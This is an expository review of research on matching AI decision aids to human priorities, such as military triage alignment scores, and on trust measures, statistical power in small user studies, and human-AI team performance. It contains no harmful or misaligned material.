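Hu and colleagues matched language models to attributes such as fairness by describing the desired priority in the prompt. To get a decision that reflected high fairness, they prompted the model five times for high fairness and five times for low fairness. They counted each high-fairness answer as a vote for the option it chose and each low-fairness answer as a vote against. With the best model, Llama 2 13B, the share of choices that matched the target rose from about 50% to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. The method did not help Falcon 7B match high targets. Both are small models from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

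Kitware later had the language model rate how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and used a simple calculation instead of the model to pick the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on merit focus and 0.2 on affiliation focus. For treating a soldier from her unit who tried to stop the attacker, the model gives ratings of 0.9 on merit and 0.7 on affiliation. For treating a civilian bystander, it gives 0.5 and 0.2. The straight-line distance from the medic's profile is 0.51 for the soldier and 0.30 for the bystander, so the system chooses to treat the bystander first. The calculation is easy to inspect, but the severity of the injuries affects the result only if one of the attributes reflects it.

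### How the alignment score works

Cohn and colleagues compare the person's distribution with the AI's using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the person's distribution, Q the AI's, and M the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The sums run over all levels of the attribute. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives a simple alignment score. In this invented example, each decision-maker's choices fall into three bands according to how strongly they favour saving the most lives.

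| Decision-maker | Low | Middle | High | Alignment with the medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Similar AI | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.99 |
| Opposite AI | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.63 |

An AI with the opposite priorities still scores 0.63, so the score isn't the percentage of decisions that match. The score can even be perfect when the medic and the AI disagree about every case. Suppose the medic favours saving the most lives in the first five of ten cases and saving the worst injured person in the other five, while the AI does the reverse. Their distributions are identical, so they get a perfect score.

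The team's newer scoring method should reduce this problem. A large group of people first answers both simple trade-offs and the realistic probes, which shows how people at each level of an attribute tend to answer each probe. Researchers then find the level that best explains a new person's answers. This method accounts for the fact that choosing to save the most lives is harder in some cases than in others.

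### What the programme found

The first results came from Cohn and colleagues, who tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, on two attributes: a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for saving patients who would recover well. Participants saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted them. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

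For the next experiment, the team shortened the scenarios, displayed a score for the severity of each patient's injuries, and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. Alignment on the number of lives now predicted trust and delegation, but alignment on quality of life did not. When the team recalculated the results with the newer scoring method, alignment on either attribute predicted both outcomes. The newer method may well be better, but the team developed it after seeing which attribute had failed, so its success on the same data is weak support for it.

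The military study by McVay and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and analysed data from 64 of the 75. They profiled each participant, then selected the AI targets that matched that person most and least closely. Participants then rated their trust in an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI that had no information about anyone's attributes.

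Alignment correlated with trust at r = .22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and r = .23 when it matched them on several. Because the researchers varied how well each AI matched the participant, this is better evidence of cause and effect than an ordinary survey correlation. But the effect is small, since the squared correlations mean that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. If we pick two of these ratings at random, the one for the better-aligned AI will be higher about 57% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Choosing the best and worst matches also tends to make a correlation larger, so alignment might explain even less when people choose between two moderately similar systems.

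Participants who had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with the much weaker-sounding correlation of .22, because a choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. A medic who rates the aligned AI 3.2 and the baseline 3.0 will probably choose the aligned one, and her choice counts as much as that of a colleague who rates them 5 and 1. Having each person choose between the two also removes differences between generous and harsh raters, which lower the correlation.

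The medic had to choose one of the systems, so her choice doesn't show that she would delegate to either if she could keep the decision herself. Kitware says the programme's second-phase target is for people to prefer an aligned system to a baseline 85% of the time. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes the target as the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a far greater achievement. The military result supports only the claim that people prefer an aligned system to a baseline.

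*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants made a triage choice and then saw a supposed decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. The alignment score was 1 for the same choice and 0 for the opposite. A matching choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. For example, if half the ratings were favourable after an opposite choice, about 65% would be after a matching one. The correlations were again small, at .22 for participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and .15 for those from Reddit.

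But the pilot's trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach was aligned with the participant's own. Participants who noticed that the decision-maker had made the same choice as them could agree with those statements without trusting it more, so the real link with trust may be weaker than the measured one.

Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the AI. Their statistical model does not support this. In its estimates, explanations had a larger effect when people disagreed with the AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

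*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (October 2025), a journal paper by the programme's researchers, gives the same general conclusion in its title. The programme's work makes it likely that people trust a decision-maker somewhat more when it shares their priorities. But these studies used similar scenarios and came from overlapping teams, so they are not independent confirmations. Dstl used the programme's methods in its British trial, but its March 2026 account gives no results.

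### Does matching the medic improve care?

None of this shows that casualties would do better with an aligned AI, since the scenarios have no agreed right answers for scoring decisions. A medic may prefer the aligned AI because it makes good decisions or only because it decides as she would, and the results would look the same.

An example from *ALIGN* (2025), a demonstration of this kind of system, shows why the difference matters. A thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both injured. The baseline AI treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious. After researchers set it to reward moral merit, it treats the other person first. A medic who cares strongly about merit would probably trust the second version more, but it makes the patient who needs urgent care wait.

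Some of these choices may have a right answer. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment in war. A system could therefore perfectly match a medic's preference for treating her own unit first and still break the rules she is supposed to follow.

In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek compares aligning AI with human experts to medical imaging. Skilled radiologists may disagree about the exact boundary of an organ, but researchers can still test software by checking whether its boundary falls within the range that experts draw. Similarly, an AI triage system could be acceptable if its decisions fall within the range of those that trusted experts make. On this view, the aim is to match trusted experts, and demanding proof of better outcomes misunderstands the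 problem.

This is persuasive when the disagreement is about values. If two casualties have equal claims and there is time to save only one, somebody has to decide whom to save. It seems better for an AI to follow an experienced medic who is accountable for the decision than a default that its developers chose without thinking about it. In such cases, an alignment score would measure success directly, and trust would be a welcome side effect.

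However, the reply addresses only part of what the programme aims to do. It depends on matching the AI to a trusted expert, whereas in the military study the AI was matched to each participant, who reported whether they trusted it. These aims differ if the participant is inexperienced. DARPA notes that novices often face such decisions when no expert is available. A novice may be better served by a system that decides like her best instructor, even if she trusts it less. DARPA also wants to find attributes that predict trust, and those may not be the ones that distinguish good medics from bad ones.

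The reply also doesn't cover the factual part of a decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate to a system with different values if it is accurate enough. In an invented example, two systems each triage 100 casualties. The first weights errors as the medic does, with a missed emergency nine times as bad as unnecessary urgent treatment, but its estimates are poor. It misses five emergencies and gives ten people unnecessary urgent treatment, for a total harm of 55 by her standard (5 × 9 + 10). The second weights a missed emergency as only four times as bad, but its estimates are better. It misses three emergencies and gives five people unnecessary urgent treatment, for a total of 32 by her standard (3 × 9 + 5). By her own values, she should choose the second system. Similarity of values therefore isn't enough to decide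 which system to use, even for someone who cares only about her own priorities.

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents the alignment score as a way of establishing appropriate trust. The score can do that for values, but trust in a system's factual estimates should depend on their accuracy, which agreement with a medic doesn't establish because the medic may be wrong. A fairer test would score the system's probability estimates against patient outcomes and use alignment only to judge how the system weighs the errors.

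### Asking people whether they feel aligned

Until recently, researchers usually wrote their own questions to measure perceived alignment. Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale in October 2026 to replace these. They collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and asked seven experts to rate the remaining 274. Then 607 people rated the best 106 after watching or reading about an AI such as a self-driving car, a photo editor or a medical care robot. The final version has 13 items, with a six-item short form.

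The scale produces two scores. Value understanding measures whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, with items such as "knows why I prefer a certain action". Value manifestation measures whether the system's actions and results reflect those values. In a new sample of 259 people, a two-factor model fitted well (CFI .969, RMSEA .058, SRMR .047), and alpha was .89 for understanding and .91 for manifestation. Both scores correlated with trust, at .60 and .64. These correlations suggest that perceived alignment and trust overlap considerably, but they are too weak to suggest that the two are the same.

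As with the Jian trust questionnaire, the split between the two factors may partly reflect how people respond to negative wording. All eight understanding items are favourable to the AI, while all five manifestation items are unfavourable, such as "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action". The researchers dropped the only favourable manifestation item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, because it fitted poorly. That item may have measured control rather than values, but without it, the effects of wording and content cannot be separated.

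Hegemann and colleagues also tested whether the scale could distinguish better systems from worse ones. People gave much better manifestation scores to a careful self-driving car than to a risky one, and to a travel assistant that planned a cheap trip to London, England, than to one that chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The scale can therefore detect obvious failures. But choosing the wrong country is mainly a failure of competence, so a low score doesn't show that a system has the wrong values.

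Participants in these studies only watched a video or read a conversation, even though the scale's definition of perceived alignment refers to people who have interacted with the system. They had no work of their own at stake. The studies also did not compare the ratings with how often the AI would have made the same choices as the participants, or with how well a person and an AI performed together. A hospital could use the scale to find out whether staff feel that a system respects their priorities, but it would need other evidence to determine whether the system actually does.

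*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, April 2026) introduced two scales that are closer to shared mental models. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers a partner's behaviour during one task. It draws on a theory that successful partners have common ground, can predict each other and can redirect each other when conditions change. The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team, including what the person feels they contribute and how much support they get from the AI. It is most useful for lasting partnerships, but researchers can also use it after a first session if the partners depended on each other enough.

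Attig and colleagues tested the scales in three studies with 409 people, using a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision-support system. Both scales distinguished between more and less cooperative partners. The scales also have versions for rating human partners, so a researcher could ask whether a medic finds the tablet as cooperative as a colleague. But the scales are designed to measure how people experience cooperation, not its results. The medic might feel that she and the tablet agree on what is happening even though it missed her last message, so researchers should also test what information each partner has.

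How aligned people feel with an AI partner may also depend on the outcome. A medic whose patient dies may rate the AI as less aligned than she would have if the patient had lived, even though its advice was the same. Researchers can guard against this by asking for her rating before she learns the outcome.

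## What small user studies can and cannot detect

Many findings on trust and alignment come from small groups, such as the 17 Army aviators, the 20 professionals who built a model with an AI agent, and the 32 people in DARPA's first alignment experiment. Studies of this size can show that people dislike a system that ignores them, but can rarely show that a system makes people's decisions slightly better.

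### Sampling error and power

Suppose a hospital gives one tablet to 20 medics and another to a different 20, then asks everyone to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Even if the tablets were identical, the two averages would differ, because one group would happen to contain more generous raters. Statisticians call this sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. For the difference between two groups of n people, it is:

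standard error = SD × √(2/n)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual ratings are spread. If it is 1 point, the standard error is 0.32 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 0.6 points between identical tablets 5% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, so here the gap has to exceed about 0.6 points.

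If the second tablet really does raise trust by 0.6 points, sampling error will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, and the study will miss the effect. Its power, the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real, is therefore about 50%. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, as Andrew Gelman and John Carlin explain in their paper on misleading results from small studies (*Beyond Power Calculations*, 2014). With 20 medics per group, this comes to about 0.9 points, or 0.9 standard deviations, which is the study's minimum detectable effect.

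That is a big difference by the usual rule of thumb, in which 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the better tablet raised trust by 0.5 standard deviations, the hospital would detect the increase only about one time in three. To detect it reliably, the hospital would need 64 medics per group, and about four times as many for an effect half that size.

The same experiment can have plenty of statistical power for one outcome and too little for another. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) describes two experiments on how people and artificial agents communicate. With 25 participants, power was only 41% for one comparison. Power reached 90% for people's ratings of the interaction's efficiency in the harder condition of the follow-up experiment.

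### Detecting better decisions

Improvements in accuracy are usually harder to detect than differences in ratings. Suppose medics sort 80% of casualties correctly with one tablet and 85% with another. The second tablet would prevent a quarter of their mistakes, which any hospital would want to know. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is roughly:

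n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared. The answer is about 900 decisions per group, so 45 clinicians making 20 decisions each might seem enough.

But decisions by the same person aren't independent. A skilled clinician gets most of her 20 cases right and a weaker one gets fewer right, so the twentieth decision tells researchers less than the first decision of somebody new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's results are. For m decisions per person, researchers multiply the required number of decisions by the design effect:

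design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each clinician makes 20 decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same clinician is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The study then needs about 2,600 decisions per group, or 131 clinicians per group and 262 in total.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which would be correct if clinicians' underlying accuracy averaged 80% with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The study would need 88 clinicians per group if the correlation were 0.05, and 217 if it were 0.2. Giving each clinician more cases helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.1, the study would still need nearly 100 clinicians per group with 100 cases each, and at least 90 per group with any number of cases.

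The table shows original calculations for 80% power. The last column assumes 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1.

| People per group | Smallest difference in ratings reliably found | Smallest rise in accuracy reliably found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 80% to 95% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 80% to 92% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 80% to 88% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 80% to 86% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 80% to 83% |

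*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) reports similar results. The researchers used pilot data to simulate their experiment and found that they needed 55 people per condition to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly four times as many.

These numbers give researchers a practical reason to measure trust, whatever its value as evidence. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes evaluating a decision aid with 50 to 60 clinicians, and its power calculation covers trust and mental workload. A later phase would examine decision quality, using stand-ins such as correct dosing, but the plan does not include trials of patient outcomes. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but if many teams make the same choice, the field will learn much more about trust than about whether patients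 benefit.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) accounts for repeated decisions in its power calculation. Each of the 34 participants chose several times between a personalised assistant's reply and another reply, but the calculation uses the number of people, not the number of choices. On that basis, the study was just large enough to detect a preference for the personalised replies if people chose them about 74% of the time.

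### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose a study has 20 clinicians per group and the better tablet raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. On the same assumptions as before, the study's power is only about 19%. The observed gain would have to be about 9 points to reach significance, nearly twice the true gain, and the average significant result would be a gain of 11 or 12 points. A hospital that bought the tablet on that evidence would get less than half the gain it expected, even if the analysis contained no mistakes.

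Gelman and Carlin call this exaggeration a magnitude, or Type M, error. At 80% power, significant results exaggerate the true effect by only 12% on average, but the exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below 50%. Below 10%, a significant result also has a substantial chance of being in the wrong direction, which they call a sign, or Type S, error.

Their main example shows that whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. An analysis of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. But earlier research had found that the proportion of girls rarely varies by more than a point or two, and the study needed a difference of at least 6.5 points to reach significance. If the true difference were 1 point, significant results would exaggerate it eightfold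 on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

Other statisticians question how useful Type S and Type M error calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds the smallest one that matters, and adjust published effect sizes for bias. Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, recommends the calculations to others but says he would not typically use them himself, because he would rather not summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how strongly the original paper recommends them. Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates. A small study's estimate is not exaggerated on average if it would have been published whatever the result.

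### No difference found, and differences found by chance

A study comparing two tablets, with 20 clinicians per group, would miss a one-quarter reduction in errors about four times in five. If it finds no significant difference in accuracy, the better tablet may still reduce errors by that much.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also showed which parts of the scan had influenced its prediction. The last increase was not significant. If we treat the 875 readings in each condition as independent, the results are compatible with explanations changing accuracy by anywhere from about −2 to +4 percentage points. The real range may be narrower, since the same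 surgeons read the same scans. The study is good evidence against a 10-point benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

To show that two tablets are about equally good, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Studies of the link between trust and reliance also need large samples. Patton found an average correlation of .15 between the two, and detecting a correlation of that size would take about 350 people, roughly twenty times as many as the aviator study had.

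Small studies also tend to measure many outcomes, since participants are expensive to recruit and it is easy to give them another questionnaire. If a tablet has no effect on ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95^10). The chance is lower when the outcomes are related, as trust and perceived alignment are.

Low power increases the share of significant results that are false. Suppose a tablet affects two of ten outcomes, and a study tests each outcome at the 5% level. With 80% power, the study will find 1.6 real effects and 0.4 false ones on average, so one in five of its significant results will be false. With 20% power, it will find 0.4 of each, so half will be false.

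Researchers who test several hypotheses can reduce the risk of a false positive by naming one main outcome in advance or by using a stricter significance threshold, though a stricter threshold requires more people. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested several hypotheses, so it lowered the threshold from .05 to .017. It therefore needed 230 people across four groups to detect a medium effect, compared with about 180 at the usual threshold.

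### A typical small study

*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that plays the board game Risk for a person. The player describes a strategy in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into specific constraints, such as placing five troops on a particular territory. A planner then looks for moves that satisfy those constraints.

Eighteen people, averaging 21.7 years old, used three versions. The aligned version followed the player's strategy, the agnostic version tried only to win, and the adversarial version worked against the player's intent. Players rated each version on trust, alignment, transparency and usability, using 7-point scales. Average trust in the aligned version was 1.76 standard deviations higher than in the agnostic one and 1.51 higher than in the adversarial one. For perceived alignment, the differences were 2.19 and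 1.67.

A study of 18 people can easily detect effects this large, but the analysis wrongly treats repeated ratings from the same people as independent. Each player rated all three versions, giving 54 sets of ratings. For transparency and usability, Alrashedy and colleagues report F(2,51), which would be correct for 54 different people. A test that accounted for the repeated ratings would be F(2,34). For trust and alignment, they used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which also assumes separate groups. The Friedman test is the usual alternative when the same people rate every version.

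The mistake probably didn't create the main results. Generous players tend to rate every version highly, and a repeated-measures test removes those differences between people, which usually makes an effect easier to detect. Treating repeated decisions as independent is more dangerous when researchers compare separate groups of clinicians, because it makes the results look more precise than they are.

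Alrashedy and colleagues also report 95% power for transparency and 99% for usability. These figures match those calculated by assuming that the observed effects were the true ones. Gelman and Carlin warn against this calculation because significant results tend to overestimate effects, which makes the power look higher than it was.

The choice of comparison matters more than the statistics. One alternative ignored what players had asked for, and the other opposed it. The study shows that people notice when a system disregards their instructions. It doesn't show how much more they would trust a system fitted to them than a competent generic one. That difference would probably be much smaller, because a generic system, such as a triage tablet that treats all medics alike, is still designed to help them.

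Players rated the adversarial version slightly higher than the agnostic one on both trust and alignment. Neither difference was significant, so we can't conclude that players preferred the adversarial version or that they trusted the two equally. But it would be worrying if trust ratings couldn't distinguish a partner that ignores the user from one that sabotages them. The user study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the version people trusted most also played best. The agnostic version may have played better, since it was designed to win.

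### How many people take part, and who they are

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined sample sizes in the 2014 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 participants.

Studies have since become larger. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) analysed 599 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found a median of 50 people in studies that compared separate groups and 28.5 in studies where everyone tried every condition. With 50 people split into two groups of 25, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. A medium-sized effect in these papers was 0.44, which the same study would detect about one time in three. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if statistically significant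 results exaggerated the true effects. The paper cites an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI had used a power analysis.

Even when researchers do a power analysis, they may assume too large an effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes an experiment on high-stakes diabetes decisions with 18 people in each of six conditions. The researchers justified that number with an assumed effect of r = .60, although the usual guideline for a large effect is .50. Other researchers choose a sample size partly by custom. For *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), two calculations gave sample sizes of 27 and 28, and the researchers rounded up to 32 to follow norms in the field. Caine cautions that a sample size isn't appropriate just because many others have used it.

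Studies with clinicians are even smaller. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explainable AI for medical images. The median study had 10 participants, and a third had more than 10. Yet 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decisions. With ten people, even a comparison in which everyone tries both versions can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Explanations may have effects that large, but selective reporting is at least as plausible, and many of the studies had no comparison group.

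Researchers can instead recruit people who are easier to find. Ud Din and colleagues excluded 90 papers because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations. In the diabetes experiment, all 108 participants were online workers, and the researchers screened out anyone with medical expertise in managing the disease because they wanted to represent ordinary users. That is reasonable for a consumer app, but the results are weak evidence about doctors. Among the CHI studies that reported whether participants were students, 19% used only students. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, 35 of which reported using experts in the relevant field.

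A larger sample does not make the participants more representative. A thousand online volunteers can give a very precise estimate of how online volunteers respond to a triage adviser, but medics might respond differently. The tasks can also be very different from clinical work. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 experiments, reports that games are among the most common settings for research on human-AI teams.

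### The case for small studies

Caine objects to reviewers who reject a paper simply because its sample is "too small". A study does not become valid at a particular sample size, since each extra participant adds some information. Some participants are also scarce, so a researcher who needs trauma surgeons may have to choose between a study of ten and no study.

Researchers can get more from the same people by having everyone try both systems. Each person then serves as their own comparison, and differences in skill or generosity cancel out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives 34 as the number of people needed to detect a medium effect this way, compared with 128 in two separate groups. (The two "medium" effects are equivalent only if a person's two scores correlate at about .5.)

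The gain can be even larger for accuracy. If each clinician makes 20 decisions with each tablet, about 40 clinicians could detect the rise from 80% to 85%, instead of 262. This assumes that everybody benefits equally and that using one tablet doesn't affect how they use the other. Both assumptions are doubtful for personalised systems, which may help some people more than others and may teach users habits they carry into the next condition. Randomising the order helps, but it can't remove every carry-over effect.

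Small studies are also good at finding design faults. If 30% of medics can't press a button while wearing gloves, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten testers will have that problem. Statistics are often unnecessary, because one medic who can't press the button is reason enough to fix it. But ten testers have only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in a hundred, so a trouble-free session is weak evidence of safety.

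*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten people spent two days with an AI agent that organises seminars by email, practising with simulated speakers before any real message went out. Participants still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context, which is useful for a designer to know. The paper also reports that comfort and reliance grew over time and correlated with parts of the design. These findings are much harder to establish with so few people, since a correlation across ten people has to reach .63 to be significant.

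Researchers often describe small user studies as pilots for larger ones. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”*, found that researchers at CHI have no shared definition of the term. A pilot can show whether the instructions make sense, how long a session takes and how much people's results vary, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect. If a team runs a pilot with ten medics, sees a large improvement and uses it to choose the sample size for the main study, that study will probably be too small as well.

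## Measuring joint performance against the person alone and the AI alone

Even a large study can mislead if it compares the human-AI pair with the wrong baseline. Most experiments compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't. Far fewer compare the pair with the AI alone, and the two comparisons often lead to opposite conclusions.

### Augmentation and synergy

Let H be the score of the person alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the two together. Then:

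augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Here max(H, A) is whichever of the two scores is higher. The pair achieves augmentation or synergy when the result is above zero.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Augmentation was therefore 14 points and synergy was −4. The AI's help made people much more accurate, but using the AI alone would have given better results. The same experimenters also had people classify bird pictures. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

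The synergy formula tends to understate synergy because it compares the team with the higher of H and A. Chance affects both scores, so the higher one tends to be an overestimate. Suppose a person and an AI are equally accurate, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher score will be 1.7 points too high on average, so a team that is exactly as accurate as either partner alone will seem 1.7 points worse. (This is an original calculation that assumes independent, normally distributed errors.) The bias shrinks as studies get larger, and it nearly disappears when one partner is clearly better.

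### What 420 papers found

The largest summary of this evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), which used AI agents to search for experiments, read them and extract the results. The agents will repeat the process as new studies appear. The first published run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI.

The experiments scored tasks from diagnosis to creative writing, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, slightly corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of people without it.

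Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the pair did worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 3.5 points. When the researchers excluded experiments with outlying results, the effect shrank to g = −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

The team's 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. The two sets have few studies in common, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of technology. The confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't good evidence that pairs are getting worse.

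Neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital. An estimated 93% of the variation between results for augmentation, and 94% for synergy, came from real differences between experiments instead of sampling error (the I² statistic). The narrow confidence intervals describe the average across all these experiments, and the next experiment's result could easily fall far outside them.

The researchers looked for features that might explain the variation. In AutoAnalysis, AI helped people more when it was better than they were at the task. The 2024 study found the same, but it found the opposite pattern for synergy. Pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was better at the task (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A strong AI seems to help people most when they have least to add. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who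 are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

The effects of other features are less certain. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 paper but made no significant difference in the 2024 paper. Giving the person and the AI different parts of the work was associated with more augmentation and more synergy in the 2026 paper. But the result for synergy was only just significant (p = .031), and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They treat all of these findings as ideas for future experiments.

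They also list other limits. Small experiments reported larger augmentation, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, although a second test for missing studies found none. The search covered only peer-reviewed papers in English. The experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from those that didn't. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI checked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading. It found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The human checks were equally small, and the researchers did them themselves.

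### How a pair can beat both partners

Synergy is possible only if the partners make different mistakes. Suppose the medic and the tablet each sort 80% of casualties correctly into two categories. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 4% of casualties, so somebody who always knew which of them to believe would be right 96% of the time. If they always fail on the same casualties, no way of choosing between them can beat 80%. In general, for error rates h and a and a correlation ρ between the errors:

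share both get wrong = ha + ρ√(h(1 − h)a(1 − a))

A correlation of .5 lowers the ceiling to 88%. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this formula to argue that above a certain correlation, no rule for combining the two answers can achieve synergy. Their simple formula for that threshold is accurate only when both partners do little better than guessing, so it isn't much use for a competent medic.

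Their theory also leaves out discussion, which can produce an answer that neither partner had at first. The medic can see that a casualty is pale and confused, while the tablet has recorded the casualty's blood pressure falling over ten minutes. Each might answer "later" from its own evidence, but the combined evidence supports "now". With numerical estimates, such as blood loss, the pair can do better without working out who is right, because the true value may lie between their two answers.

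When the medic does have to choose, she needs some sign of whose answer to take. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much the AI's confidence can help. Their 110 online participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their answer, and learned the correct one. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs.

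Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means confidence was useless. The last two columns apply the formulas above to the group averages.

| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence flagged errors | Person before advice | Person after advice | Augmentation | Synergy |
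|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | +10 | +1 |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | +14 | +3 |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | +20 | +7 |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | +25 | +12 |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | +21 | +21 |

Joint accuracy ranged from 67% to 78% across four equally accurate AIs. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, yet people did as well with it as with the best of the other four. A hospital that chose the most accurate AI could therefore end up with a worse team than if it had chosen a less accurate one.

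This is convincing evidence that an AI's ability to flag its errors matters, but the conditions were ideal. Participants got feedback after every answer, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant, and no real system flags its errors 99% of the time by design. The trade-off between accuracy and flagging errors may also be less common in practice. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older language models on one reading test and found that the more accurate models also tended to be better at flagging their errors (correlation .84).

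### Trials with doctors

Doctors' results with AI have been mixed. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic problems. The clinician and a customised GPT system assessed each problem independently, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% when they used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

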